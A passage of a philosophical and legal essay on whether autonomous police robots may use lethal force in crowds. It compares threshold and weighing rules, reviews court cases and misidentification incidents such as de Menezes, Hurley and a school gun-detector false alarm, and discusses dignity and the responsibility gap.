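The draft prohibitions avoid this result because they define innocence by whether a person poses a threat, not by whether he is to blame, which is in effect Thomson's position. The drawback is that the robot treats a sick man who may be blameless the same way it treats a murderer.

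### Three cases compared

The table below compares the rules as the facts change, first in the ordinary square and then in the case of the gunman whose hostage any shot would kill. In the second case, the hostage is the only bystander the shot endangers, and the other numbers stay the same.

In the last case, a man drives a lorry at 200 people with a hostage beside him in the cab. She is between the robot and the driver, so the robot can stop the lorry only with a shot that kills her. To keep the sums simple, we assume that the shot is certain to work and that all 200 people will die without it.

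| Case | Expected innocent deaths if the robot holds fire | Expected innocent deaths if it fires | Ban on knowingly killing innocents | Weighing rule | Threshold of 20 saved per innocent killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The square | 2.85 | 0.71 | May fire | Must fire | Depends on whether the threshold covers risk |
| Gunman with a hostage | 2.85 | 1.61 | Must hold fire | Must fire | Must hold fire |
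| Lorry with a hostage | 200 | 1 | Must hold fire | Must fire | May fire |

Of the three rules, only the threshold rule treats the two hostages differently. Shooting through the gunman's hostage saves about two people for each innocent person killed, far below the threshold of 20, while shooting through the lorry driver's hostage saves 200. Even if the estimate for the lorry were ten times too high, the shot would still reach the threshold.

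Many people would welcome that difference, but the German judges who protected the passengers of hijacked aircraft would probably not. The lorry driver's hostage is as trapped as those passengers, and the judges refused to make the state's power to kill passengers depend on how many people were on the ground.

The wording "may fire" also leaves the programmer to decide whether the robot fires. A person with permission to do something can still choose whether to do it, but the robot's software must determine whether it fires. If the legislature wants the weighing rule to take over above the threshold, the robot must shoot.

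### Whether the threshold covers risk

In the square, the shot on average saves 2.28 people from the attacker and kills 0.14 innocent people, counting both bystanders and a suspect who turns out to be innocent. That is about 16 lives saved for each expected innocent death. If the threshold of 20 applies to risked deaths, the robot must hold fire. If it applies only to deaths that are certain, the robot can follow the weighing rule and shoot.

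Small changes would reverse the stricter verdict. The ratio rises to about 22 if the gunman would kill four people instead of three, and just passes 20 if the robot is 98% sure of its target instead of 95%. Leaving out the danger to an innocent suspect raises the ratio to about 23, so the verdict also depends on counting him with the bystanders. At Nagel's figure of fifty, the robot could not fire even if it were certain of its target, because the danger to bystanders alone would limit the ratio to 24.

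Restricting the threshold to certain deaths would be a mistake, for the reason Huemer gave against prohibitions that apply only to certainties. If a hostage had a 1% chance of surviving, death would not be certain, so the robot would follow the weighing rule and shoot.

Requiring a benefit in proportion to the risk works better. A police car racing to the square might have a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a pedestrian. The trip would need to save only 0.002 lives on average to justify that risk, so the rule would not stop the police from responding. The rule also avoids Huemer's problem of a series of shots that are permissible one by one but too dangerous together, because ten shots that each save 16 people per innocent death have the same ratio in total.

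The drawback of a threshold is that it makes the prohibition resemble weighing. A rule that requires 20 lives saved for each expected innocent death permits the same actions as a weighing rule that counts every innocent person the robot kills as 20 deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a threshold that varies with how wrong the act is may be equivalent to a kind of consequentialism that gives extra weight to what the agent does.

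For a philosopher, that may be a serious defeat, since deontologists usually want to say more than that killing counts heavily against an action. A legislature might not mind, because the rule would protect bystanders much more strongly than simple weighing, and legislators could adopt it without settling which tradition it came from.

### Is any threshold arbitrary?

Alexander objects that nothing in deontology explains why the threshold should be one number instead of another. If a robot may kill one hostage to save 20 people, why not to save 19?

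He also showed how strange the results can be near the threshold. If 19 people are in the lorry's path, the robot must hold fire, and all of them die. If one more pedestrian steps into the road, the robot may kill the hostage, and all 20 survive. Someone could therefore save the 19 by pushing a stranger in front of the lorry, and the stranger would be unharmed.

A drafter could refuse to count anyone whom someone else had deliberately endangered. That would remove the reason to push people into the road, but the lives of the 19 would still depend on whether somebody else happened to be crossing.

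Ellis (1992), in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, took the objection further with a case in which terrorists will kill a number of people unless someone commits a murder. A moderate deontologist forbids the murder if it would save one person but allows it if it would save 400. Somewhere between those numbers, the act must change from wrong to right, and Ellis found no satisfactory account of where.

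One reply is that a wise person can judge when the stakes are high enough. Ellis called this "little more than bluff and rhetoric", because nobody has explained what standard the wise person would use. The wrongness of murder is not supposed to come from its consequences, so it is unclear how anyone could weigh it against them.

Ellis also found it hard to believe that there is a correct number nobody has discovered. If the cut-off were 27 deaths, some fact would have to explain why 26 were too few, and it is hard to see what that fact could be.

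The most popular reply, according to Ellis, is that no exact number exists. A heap of sand has no exact minimum size either, yet people still recognise heaps. This may be right about morality, but it does not help someone writing software, because the robot needs an instruction for 19 people and for 20, even if both cases lie in a grey area.

Moore answers Alexander in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) by comparing how stringent the duties are on each side of the threshold. Below it, the duty not to kill an innocent person defeats the reasons for killing her because it is more stringent. When enough lives are at stake, the duty to save them becomes more stringent. The same comparison explains both results, so the threshold is not an ad hoc addition to escape counterexamples.

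That is a good answer to the objection that thresholds do not belong in deontology. It does much less to justify a threshold of 20 rather than 19, because a drafter would still need a way to measure how stringent each duty is.

Ellis's comparison with speed limits suggests a better defence for a legislature. People disagree about when a driver may break the limit to take a heart patient to hospital, but they know what kind of reason matters, because the limit exists to reduce the risk of death and injury. A legislature could likewise choose its threshold for a practical purpose. If robots tended to overestimate the number of people they could save by a factor of ten, a threshold of 20 would mean they saved at least two for each innocent person they killed.

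The legislature could then raise or lower the number in response to evidence about real errors. The line would still produce odd results in borderline cases, as a speed limit does when a driver is fined for going one mile an hour over it, but the legislature could explain roughly why it drew the line there. This defence is mainly consequentialist, so it would not satisfy Ellis's deontologist.

### The Moscow theatre siege

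Courts usually avoid naming a ratio, even when judging an operation that killed many of the people it was supposed to save. On 23 October 2002, heavily armed Chechen separatists took hundreds of people hostage in the Dubrovka theatre in Moscow. They had explosives in the main auditorium and demanded that Russian troops leave Chechnya. After three days, the security forces pumped in gas to make everyone unconscious, then stormed the building. The siege left 130 people dead, according to Odynova's *Strasbourg Awards Dubrovka Hostages $1.6M* (2011).

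Survivors and relatives took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights, which decided *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* in December 2011. Russia argued that the gas was harmless and that the hostages had died because they were ill or weakened by the siege. The judges found it "unthinkable" that 125 people of different ages had died almost simultaneously from existing health problems. They concluded that the gas was a primary cause of many of the deaths.

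The judges nevertheless found that using the gas did not in itself violate the right to life. An explosion would probably have killed all the hostages, negotiations had produced little, and the authorities had good reason to consider storming the theatre the "lesser evil". The gas did not knock out every attacker at once, but it made an explosion less likely.

The judges distinguished the gas from bombs and missiles because the authorities did not intend it to kill and it left the hostages a high chance of survival. For the same reason, they thought the hostages were in a less desperate position than the passengers in the German aviation case. They also gave the authorities some leeway over military decisions made quickly, in secret and without control of the building.

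The judges applied a stricter standard to the planning and conduct of the rescue, because the authorities had had about two days to prepare and controlled the area outside. They found a violation here. Planners expected gunshot and blast wounds, so hospitals had called in mostly surgeons when they needed toxicologists. Nobody seems to have told the medics about the gas until the evacuation was almost over.

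The mass evacuation began at least 80 minutes after the gas was released, and the longer people breathed it, the more of them were likely to die. Rescuers laid many unconscious people on their backs, where they could choke. One bus had a single paramedic for 22 people in a critical state, and one hospital received 213 victims in half an hour. The judges found a separate violation because the investigation was neither thorough nor independent. The authorities had destroyed the crisis team's working papers and never gave investigators the formula of the gas.

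A threshold of 20 would have been much stricter than the court was. If the authorities had expected the gas to kill 125 hostages, they would have needed to save 2,500 people, far more than the attackers were holding. But the gas endangered the same people it could save, and a hostage who expected the bombs to go off might have chosen the gas for herself. The lorry driver's hostage has no such reason to accept the shot, unless she would die in the crash anyway.

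Most people in the square are in a position more like that of the theatre hostages, because the shot that endangers them also protects them. An innocent suspect gains nothing from the shot. A legislature could therefore accept a lower threshold for risks to people whom the shot also protects, and keep the higher one for suspects and hostages who would be safer if the robot did not shoot.

*Finogenov* also shows that a rule about when to fire would leave out part of what the police owe bystanders. A robot that sprayed an irritant over a crowd might satisfy every threshold and still cause avoidable deaths if the ambulance crews did not know what was in it. The combined rule needs a duty on the people who send the robot out:

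Whoever deploys the robot must arrange medical care for everyone its force may injure and tell the medics what kind of force it uses, either beforehand or at the moment of use.

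## Reading the context in a crowd

In the square example, the robot is 95% sure that the man is the attacker, and the rules so far take that figure as given. A real robot would have to estimate it from pictures and sound while people ran across its view. It would need to determine whether the man is holding a weapon, whether he is the one who fired, and whether he is still attacking anyone. The person it sees might be trying to surrender, or might be ill, a child with a toy, a plain-clothes officer, or somebody trying to stop the real gunman.

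No rule works without these facts. A prohibition, like Arkin's governor, does not protect a person the software has mislabelled, and a weighing rule gives the wrong answer if the robot misjudges how much doubt there is.

### The man who stopped the gunman

On 21 June 2021 Ronald Troyke, who had a rifle and a shotgun, ambushed and killed a police officer in the shopping district of Arvada, Colorado. Johnny Hurley, 40, ran out of a nearby shop and used his own handgun to shoot Troyke, according to The Journal's *No charges for officer who killed man hailed as hero* (2021). Hurley then picked up Troyke's rifle.

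Officer Kraig Brownlow had been working in a police substation in the same district. In the first minutes, he did not know that his colleague was dead and was trying to work out what was happening, Colorado Public Radio (2021) reported. According to 9News, he saw Hurley handling the handgun and the rifle, took him for the gunman and killed him. In *CIRT 21-05, the shooting of Mr. John Hurley*, the First Judicial District Attorney's Office found the shooting legally justified by the "perceived threat".

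A better gun detector would not have saved Hurley, because he was holding two guns and there had been a shooting. Brownlow did not know that in the previous minute Hurley had come out of a shop and shot a murderer.

The square example leaves out rescuers. Suppose an innocent man in the robot's sights is a rescuer with an 80% chance of stopping the real attacker. Shooting at him would cause 2.72 deaths on average, 0.8 for the rescuer himself and 1.92 among the people he would have saved. Under the weighing rule, the minimum confidence for firing would rise from 28% to about 55%. At 95% the robot should still fire, so the decision depends heavily on whether that 95% is accurate.

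### Jean Charles de Menezes

On 21 July 2005, two weeks after suicide bombers had killed 52 people in London, four men tried and failed to set off more bombs on the city's transport network. A gym card in one of their bags led police to a block of flats in south London, where they hoped to find a suspect named Hussain Osman. Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician, lived in the block. When he left the next morning, the officer watching the door was relieving himself and did not film him.

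Surveillance officers followed de Menezes onto a bus. He got off at Brixton, found the Underground station closed and got back on, which some officers took as a trick to shake off followers. Nobody in the surveillance team firmly identified him as Osman, but the firearms officers came to believe that somebody had. They ran onto his train at Stockwell station and shot de Menezes, who had no bomb, seven times in the head.

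Firearms officers later said that one of them had shouted "armed police" and that de Menezes had moved towards them. The 2008 inquest jury rejected both claims. Another jury had already convicted the Metropolitan Police of breaking health and safety law by endangering the public, but prosecutors charged no individual officer.

As in Gibraltar in 1988, the people who fired acted on a certainty that their colleagues had never had. Software could do better because it can pass on a probability at each step, whereas "possibly him" on a police radio easily turns into "it's him". A machine might also have checked whether Brixton station was open. But it would first have had to treat that as relevant, and once anyone suspects a man of being a bomber, his ordinary behaviour starts to look like evidence.

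The case also shows why warnings do not always solve the problem. Police may fear that a warning would prompt a bomber to detonate. If they shoot without warning, an innocent suspect has no chance to correct their mistake.

### What American courts would ask

The leading American case on police use of force began with a medical emergency. In November 1984 Dethorne Graham, a diabetic in Charlotte, North Carolina, felt an insulin reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a shop for orange juice. He saw a long queue and hurried out. An officer named Connor thought this suspicious and stopped the car. Other officers arrived, assumed Graham was drunk and handcuffed him. Graham's foot was broken before Connor learned that nothing had happened at the shop.

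In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court told judges to consider how serious the suspected crime is, whether the suspect poses an immediate threat to anyone's safety, and whether he is resisting arrest or trying to flee. They must take the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight. The Court also wrote that reasonableness is "not capable of precise definition or mechanical application".

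The judges used that phrase to describe how courts should apply the test, so it doesn't show that robots can't apply it. Modern software can also learn from examples without a precise definition. But finding enough examples would be hard, because court rulings about shootings in crowds are rare, and many depend on what an officer had heard or been through earlier, which a video clip may not show. Graham's own behaviour would have been misleading too. A camera outside the shop would have recorded a man rushing in and straight out again, then leaving in what looked like a getaway car.

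In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how far back a court should look when judging a police shooting. In 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes for unpaid tolls. Barnes looked through some papers, said he might have identification in the boot, opened it and switched off the engine. When Felix ordered him out, Barnes opened his door but started the car again. Felix jumped onto the doorsill as the car began to move and, although he could not see inside, fired two shots into the car, killing Barnes.

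Two seconds passed between Felix's jump and his first shot. The lower courts looked only at those two seconds, in which an officer clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach, holding that judges must consider all relevant earlier events because these may make an ambiguous movement look threatening or harmless. The Court pointed to an earlier case in which police shot a driver whose car had almost stopped. He had just led them on a five-minute chase that sometimes passed 100 miles an hour, so they had reason to think he would drive off again.

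Under *Barnes*, courts judge a shooting afterwards by the facts the officer knew at the time. The ruling does not specify how long an officer, or a robot, must watch before firing. Nor did the judges decide whether an officer who creates the danger himself, for instance by jumping onto a moving car, has a weaker defence. But a police force whose robot judged people from the last three seconds of video would be in an awkward position, because the Court said that judges may not wear "chronological blinders", and the robot would ignore earlier events that judges must consider.

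A robot with a longer memory could know more than an officer. If one had been hovering over Arvada from the start, it could have seen Troyke kill the policeman and Hurley shoot Troyke while Brownlow was still indoors. But it would have had to keep track of both men. If its software had lost sight of them behind a parked van and then mixed them up, it would have identified Hurley as the policeman's killer.

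### The deadly design problem

In *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, Asaro (2016) used the term "deadly design problem" for the question of how an engineer should design a robot's interactions with people if it can shoot them. A longer draft from the same year, *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?*, works through the problem from the point of view of someone who has to build the robot.

The engineer must first choose which law the robot will follow. American states and police departments have different rules on force, and Asaro argues that most of them fall short of federal standards, which in turn fall short of international ones. A robot that followed a weak local rule perfectly could shoot people whom the United Nations' principles protect. Asaro thinks engineers should build to the international standard and follow local law only where it is stricter.

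The robot then has to interpret what people do. Most of the examples below come from Asaro:

| What the robot observes | Dangerous explanation | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A hand goes into a pocket | He is reaching for a gun | An officer has asked for his identity card |
| Someone ignores a shouted order | She is defying the police | She is deaf or having a seizure |
| A child holds a pistol | It is loaded | It is a toy that has lost its orange tip |
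| A man swings a long metal object | It is a club | He is walking with a crutch |
| A woman carries a rifle down the street | She is about to attack | Local law lets her carry it openly |

Police and the public may interpret the same movement differently. Los Angeles police officers beat Rodney King in 1991 as he lay on the ground. At their trial, defence experts went through the video frame by frame and argued that a movement of his ankle showed he meant to get up and fight. Most people would see a man reacting to a blow. Asaro suggests that robots should perhaps read gestures as the public does, since people cannot avoid a gesture if they don't know the police consider it threatening.

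Commands are also difficult to use, especially in a crowd. If a robot shouts "drop it" across a square, 500 people hear the order and most of them are holding something. The gunman may not hear it over the screaming. If someone drops a phone and runs, the robot has to interpret this partial compliance.

A police robot must also recognise when the danger has passed. Asaro argues that it must reduce its use of force when a suspect raises his hands or calls out "don't shoot". The robot has to give every suspect the chance to surrender, even though some attackers will only pretend to.

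Intentions are harder to judge than gestures. Asaro accepts that robots may eventually predict the path of a bullet or a car at least as well as people do. An individual's next action is less predictable, and acting on a prediction can change it. If a robot predicts that a confused man is about to turn violent and moves in on him, he may lash out in response. Partly for these reasons, Asaro called on researchers to stop designing robots that use violent force on people.

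Some of the technical objections are now dated. Asaro was writing when Apple's Siri was a good example of speech recognition, and thought that recognising intentional threats would be nearly impossible for any foreseeable machine. Current AI models can follow speech in a video, describe what people are doing and suggest an innocent reason for a hand in a pocket. But better software cannot supply a fact that no sensor recorded, and it does not settle whose interpretation of a gesture should count.

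A drafter could deal with part of the problem by limiting what counts as evidence:

The robot may treat a person as an attacker only if it has seen that person attack someone who posed no threat, or has a confirmed report from someone who saw the attack. Holding a weapon, disobeying an order and resembling a suspect are not enough. If the robot loses sight of the attacker, it must identify them again before using force. It must hold fire once the person stops attacking or tries to surrender.

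The words "who posed no threat" are meant to protect someone like Hurley, because a robot that saw only his shot at Troyke would have seen one man attack another. But the clause also means that a robot arriving between two of a gunman's shots, with no witness, must wait until he fires at somebody else. It also could not shoot a suicide bomber whom nobody had seen attack anyone. A legislature might want an exception for bombers, but that could allow mistakes like the killing of de Menezes, whom police shot because they thought he was a bomber.

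### One attacker in 100,000

Even when software is very accurate, most of its alarms will be false if it is looking for something rare. Suppose police scan 100,000 people at a festival, one of whom is an attacker, using software that detects 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 100 people who are not attackers and, most likely, the one who is.

Suppose a robot scans a crowd of 100,000 people that includes one attacker, and its detector flags 99% of attackers and 0.1% of innocent people. It will almost certainly flag the attacker, but it will also flag about 100 innocent people. The chance that a flagged person is the attacker is therefore 0.99 divided by about 101, or roughly 1%. If the robot fired at everyone it flagged, it would shoot at about 100 innocent people for each attacker.

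The rules for lethal force depend on the chance that a flagged person is guilty, which is not the same as the detector's 99%. An alarm at this festival would justify 95% confidence only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than one innocent person in 1.9 million. Even 28% confidence would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 40,000.

An alarm from the same detector is more likely to be right if shots have been fired and one of the 500 people in the square must be the attacker. On average, the detector will wrongly flag 0.5 of the 499 innocent people, so an alarm has about a two-thirds chance of being right. If a second, independent test with the same error rates flagged the same person, that chance would rise above 99.9%.

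This is the best argument for letting a robot combine several kinds of evidence. But the tests have to be independent, which is hard to arrange. Two cameras filming the same hand in the same poor light may produce the same error.

The calculations also depend on the detector looking for the right thing. Where many people legally carry guns, a detector that treats anyone with a gun as an attacker could identify every gun correctly and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags.

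### Weapon detectors in schools

American schools routinely use gun-detection software. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was eating Doritos with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Omnilert's software, which searches the school's camera footage for guns, flagged him. It put the probability of a gun at 90%, according to a lawsuit described in *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). Allen said he had been holding the packet with "two hands and one finger out" (*One Incident Shows How AI Still Isn't the Perfect Solution*, Campus Security Today, 2025).

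Omnilert's staff reviewed the alert and passed it on at 7.04 pm. By 7.06 school safety officials and a police representative had looked at the images and cancelled it, according to a timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025). The principal did not notice the cancellation and contacted the school's police officer at 7.17. The first patrol officer arrived six minutes later.

According to the boys' lawsuit, eight officers, several with guns drawn, forced them to their knees and handcuffed them. Simpson (2026) reports in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* that one officer thanked them for not running away, since "that would have been a real problem".

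Maryland's inspector general for education investigated the incident. The position and angle of Allen's hand had set off the alarm more than the packet itself had. The Baltimore Banner reported that the principal had enlarged the picture on a phone, which can make a cancellation message easy to overlook. People corrected the software's initial mistake within two minutes, but a person then undid the correction.

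The inspector general's wider figures suggest that real threats are rare. Omnilert's monitoring system filtered out 96% of what the software flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the schools over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police, so fewer than one flag in 2,500 did. Matthews points out that the other flags were not all errors, because some involved replicas or objects worth a closer look.

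A low figure like this is tolerable in a system that alerts people. When a person checks every alarm, a false one usually takes a minute to dismiss, so it makes sense to accept many of them to miss fewer guns. An engineer who connected the same software to a weapon would have to require much stronger evidence, and the system would then miss more attackers. The software's 90% is also only a score, and someone would have to check how many alerts with that score were real before a weighing rule could use it as a probability.

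Other schools have had mixed results. A few weeks after the Kenwood stop, police searched another Baltimore County school because of an Omnilert alert and found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. A student wounded in a fatal school shooting in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert because its software allegedly failed to detect the attacker's handgun. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district where an AI system identified six real firearms.

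The closest thing to a recent test in a crowd was at Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania, which tried sensors near its entrances that use Wi-Fi signals to look for hidden weapons. The system repeatedly confused binders, metal water bottles and battery packs with weapons. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but its superintendent said the result was "not near 95%" and switched the system off, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The manufacturer replied that Hempfield was a test site and that the product was still in development.

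Cameras and Wi-Fi sensors fail in different ways, so Hempfield is weak evidence about what a robot's camera would do. All these systems also had an easier task than a police robot would, because they had to report a weapon but did not have to work out who was attacking whom.

### Mistakes by human officers

Human officers also misread people when they judge from a few seconds of evidence. In November 2014 a man called the Cleveland police about someone pointing a pistol at people in a park. He said that the gun was probably fake and that the person holding it was probably a juvenile, but the dispatcher did not pass this on. An officer shot Tamir Rice, who was 12 and had a toy gun, within two seconds of arriving.

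Fear makes human officers more likely to make such mistakes, but it would not affect a robot. Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues (2012) had 36 police officers react to suspects on a screen, who either drew a gun or surrendered. In some trials, a device could fire small plastic bullets at the officers, and in those trials they shot more of the suspects who were surrendering.

Racial bias is harder to compare. Joshua Correll and colleagues (2002) asked volunteers to play a video game in which they had to shoot armed men and spare unarmed ones. Under time pressure, the players were more likely to shoot an unarmed man if he was Black. When Correll's group later tested police officers, race affected how fast they reacted but had little effect on whom they shot. In more realistic simulations, Lois James and colleagues (2016) found that officers were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed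 white ones. People may behave differently when they know researchers are watching, so none of these experiments settles how much bias affects real shootings.

Evidence from actual police work is more worrying. A New York State task force reported in 2010 that American police had killed 26 fellow officers over three decades after mistaking them for criminals. Ten of the 14 killed since 1995 were people of colour. Plain-clothes officers could carry a transmitter that robots recognise, which might prevent some such deaths, but Hurley would not have had one.

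Software can also be biased. Maryland's inspector general found no bias in the Kenwood alarm, reasoning that the program looks at moving objects and does not consider race. Allen's grandfather still believes that race played a part, and asked whether the principal would have alerted the police about white boys. The inspector general's reasoning is incomplete, because a program that never receives information about race can still make more mistakes about dark hands than pale ones. Investigators would have to compare its error rates for different groups to find out whether it does. Asaro adds that police would probably send more robots to poor and minority neighbourhoods. Even if the software were equally accurate everywhere, the people it scanned most often would suffer most of its false alarms.

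The eight officers at Kenwood had been told to expect an armed suspect, but none fired. They came close enough to see the boys' hands, asked Allen whether he had a gun and searched him. Their caution is as much a part of the human record as the shootings, but it is easy to overlook because officers who hold fire seldom make the news.

A fair trial would put officers and robots through the same staged scenes with the same information, and count both the innocent people each shot and the attackers each missed. The trial would have to be large, because a robot that got through 300 scenes without shooting an innocent person could still have a true error rate as high as 1%. Confirming the one-in-1.9-million rate from the festival would take nearly six million scans without a false alarm. Police could collect that many by filming ordinary passers-by with the weapon disconnected. But testers would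 have to stage cases like Hurley's, since police could not collect many real ones, and the actors may behave differently because they know they won't be shot.

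## Deciding whether a machine may make the judgement

Misidentification is a good reason not to let today's software fire a weapon, but engineers may eventually make such errors less common. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) imagined a test for weapons in war. Experts would compare the results of attacks by people and by machines, without knowing which were which, and a machine would pass if its results were consistently at least as good. Suppose a police robot passed such a test in crowds, and so applied its rule as accurately as a good officer.

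This assumption sets aside many common objections. Human Rights Watch, for example, warned that people may not know how to behave when facing a robot, which could then mistake their fear for a threat. It also warned that a robot could not talk a gunman into surrendering. A robot with either problem would probably fail the test.

Some people would let a robot that passed the test decide for itself. Heyns thought the test showed only whether machines can do the job, not whether they should.

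### Dignity

Heyns argued that a machine should never use force on people without meaningful human control, even if it could save many lives. He considered control meaningful when people are the real decision-makers, so that others can hold them to account. The pilot of a remote-controlled drone is far from the killing but still decides on it. Heyns wrote that the people behind an autonomous weapon are also "psychologically" absent, because none of them chooses the specific target at the time.

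Human Rights Watch developed the argument in 2025, holding that dignity concerns how a decision to kill is made as well as who is killed, so the objection would stand even if the machine never made an error. A robot cannot understand what a life is worth, since it has none to lose, and it feels no compassion for the person it might kill. Its makers must also describe the people it may kill as patterns of data long before any encounter, and it will treat everyone who fits a pattern the same way.

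The argument about compassion is partly about results. Human Rights Watch cites a former US Army Ranger who found that most people strongly resist killing, and this resistance can save people whom the law would allow them to kill. But if the robot's results are as good as a good officer's, the comparison already includes the lives that compassion saves. The remaining argument is that it matters in itself whether the one who kills you understands what killing is.

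Heyns (2016), *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems*, argues that the case against autonomy is stronger in policing than in war, because police have a duty to protect the public and the law on police force calls for more personal judgement than the law of war. A soldier may attack people because they belong to the enemy's forces, without checking that they threaten anyone at the time, whereas a police officer may kill only a particular person who poses an immediate threat. Software sorts people into categories, which is closer to the judgement the law requires of soldiers than to the one it requires of police.

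Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, doubts that dignity can settle the matter, since people appeal to it both for and against practices such as assisted suicide. He argues that someone who programs a weapon to kill civilians wrongs them just as a bomber pilot would, so the fault lies in how people use the weapon. Enemy soldiers have no moral claim against attack during combat, so it is hard to say how a machine that attacks them violates their dignity.

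The gunman in the square has also lost his protection, and the German judges in the hijacking case found that killing attackers does not violate their dignity. A defender of Human Rights Watch could answer that this establishes whether the police may kill him, but leaves open who or what may make that decision. Similarly, a plainly guilty man still has a right to a trial before a judge.

Unlike a trial, stopping a gunman cannot wait, which weakens this analogy. If no officer can reach the square in time, an average of 2.14 more people die when the robot is kept from firing, and they have dignity too. Proponents of the argument also tend to compare the robot with an officer who reflects before she shoots. But the officer who killed Tamir Rice fired within two seconds of arriving, which left little time to consider the value of the boy's life.

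*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Human Rights Law* claims more narrowly that people should keep decisions involving complex and often conflicting values. This would allow a robot to stop an armed attacker in an empty field more readily than in the square, where somebody must decide how much danger to bystanders is acceptable. But a legislature could make that decision beforehand by setting a limit, so even the narrower claim does not clearly rule out the shot.

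### Who answers for a wrongful death

When an officer kills the wrong person, investigators can question her and a court can punish her if she was at fault. Heyns told a United Nations committee in 2014 that less personal involvement by police raised the question of "who is responsible if things go wrong", as Common Dreams (2014) reported.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of this worry in *Killer Robots* (2007). He was writing about war, but his argument applies easily to the square. Suppose the robot kills a man who was holding an umbrella. Its programmers can say that nobody could have predicted what a learning system would do there. The commander can say that she sent the robot but did not choose the man. Punishing the robot would be pointless. Sparrow concluded that killing in war is permissible only if somebody can fairly be blamed for it, and that nobody can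 when an autonomous robot does the killing. Later writers call this the responsibility gap.

Greater accuracy does not solve the problem of accountability, because a robot as good as a good officer would still sometimes kill the wrong person. Heyns considered accountability part of the right to life, so in his view a state violates that right if nobody can be held accountable for a wrongful killing, however rare such killings are.

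The simplest remedy is to name someone in advance who will take responsibility. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) notes that this would provide accountability but might be unfair to the person named. Enemark's written evidence to a British parliamentary committee, *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, calls such a person a "predesignated scapegoat" if they could neither understand the machine nor intervene. Blaming them would also leave the real cause of the death uncorrected.

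Leveringhaus thinks Sparrow is too quick to excuse the people who deploy the weapon. They may not know what it will do, but they know it may do something unexpected, and they choose to expose others to that risk. States can also pay for harm that no official intended. In Afghanistan, Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base without permission and murdered civilians. The United States compensated those affected, although Bales had acted outside the chain of command.

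Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, also argues that people remain responsible for what a machine does, because it works within limits they have set. But he sees this as a reason not to use AI weapons. If a machine learns, those people can no longer control or predict its particular choices, so they must accept blame, and perhaps punishment, for decisions they did not make and could not have stopped.

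Bellaby does not think people become less responsible for a death because others share the responsibility. He considers what duty of care each person had, what they knew or should have known, and how far their choices led to the death. A careful programmer bears some responsibility, but less than others do, because other people later decided to use the machine. The soldier who presses the launch button makes almost no difference to what the machine does. Commanders and senior policymakers bear the most responsibility. In a police force, that would mean the chief who sent the robot and the politicians who allowed its use.

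Whether this is unfair depends on what the law blames the chief for. A chief who permits high-speed chases cannot know whom one of them will kill, but the law can fairly blame her for sending untrained drivers into busy streets. It could likewise blame her for sending out a robot that nobody had tested in crowds. If she took all reasonable care and the robot still killed an innocent man, perhaps nobody would be to blame. The same can be true when a human officer makes a reasonable mistake, though autonomous robots may make such cases more common.

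Miller (2025) would fill the gap in responsibility by designing jobs with specific duties. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. Analysts confirm this from close-up drone pictures, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each is responsible for their own part, and all are jointly responsible for the death. An institution can create new duties by creating new roles, and can then discipline or prosecute people who fail in them. Miller would even consider criminal liability for a whole unit if its members jointly caused a very bad outcome.

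A police force could copy this by making one official responsible for testing the robot, another for deploying it and a third for monitoring it. But Miller does not extend his solution to fully autonomous police robots. He would prohibit weapons that nobody can override, and he assumes that using autonomous weapons for law enforcement in orderly, peacetime conditions is unacceptable.

Suppose robots cut wrongful killings from 20 a year to 10, but courts could still find someone to blame only when officers did the killing. It would be strange to keep the officers for that reason, since the state would be accepting ten more deaths a year so that it had people to punish. A deontologist may still insist that a bereaved family has a right to an answer from someone who could have acted differently. That is a reason to design the jobs well, but it is a weak reason to accept more deaths.

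### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published a different pair of objections in 2015. One is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of instructions, because it takes abilities such as moral imagination and the capacity to adjust principles to particular cases. This is a claim about what machines can do, so a robot that matched good officers in every kind of crowd would be strong evidence against it.

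Their other objection is that a machine would not act for the right reasons, even if it always did what a good person would do. They compare it to a soldier who is unmoved by the harm he causes but obeys the laws of war. He does nothing forbidden, yet many people would be uneasy about giving him a gun.

Miller and Enemark both argue that a machine cannot respond to innocence as such, only to physical signs that its programmers have chosen to stand for it. Miller's example is a rule to shoot only at "weapons-carrying bipeds" in light blue uniforms who are not close to other bipeds. The signs may fit the moral categories well, but the machine does not care whether they do. Current AI models can discuss moral dilemmas fluently. This makes it harder to maintain that software cannot recognise a moral consideration, but it does not show that the software cares about one.

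The indifferent soldier may trouble us partly because we fear what he would do when nobody was watching. Testers could measure that risk in a robot, and we are assuming it is no greater than in a good officer. The people in the square also have more at stake than their rescuer's motives. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser called delegating moral judgements to robots "morally problematic", but saving enough lives might outweigh that objection.

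It also matters whether the robot is choosing or carrying out someone else's choice. An airbag has no reasons of its own for inflating, and nobody objects to this, because the engineers who designed it had good reasons. If a police robot is a tool in the same sense, the reasons for its shots are those of the people who wrote its rule.

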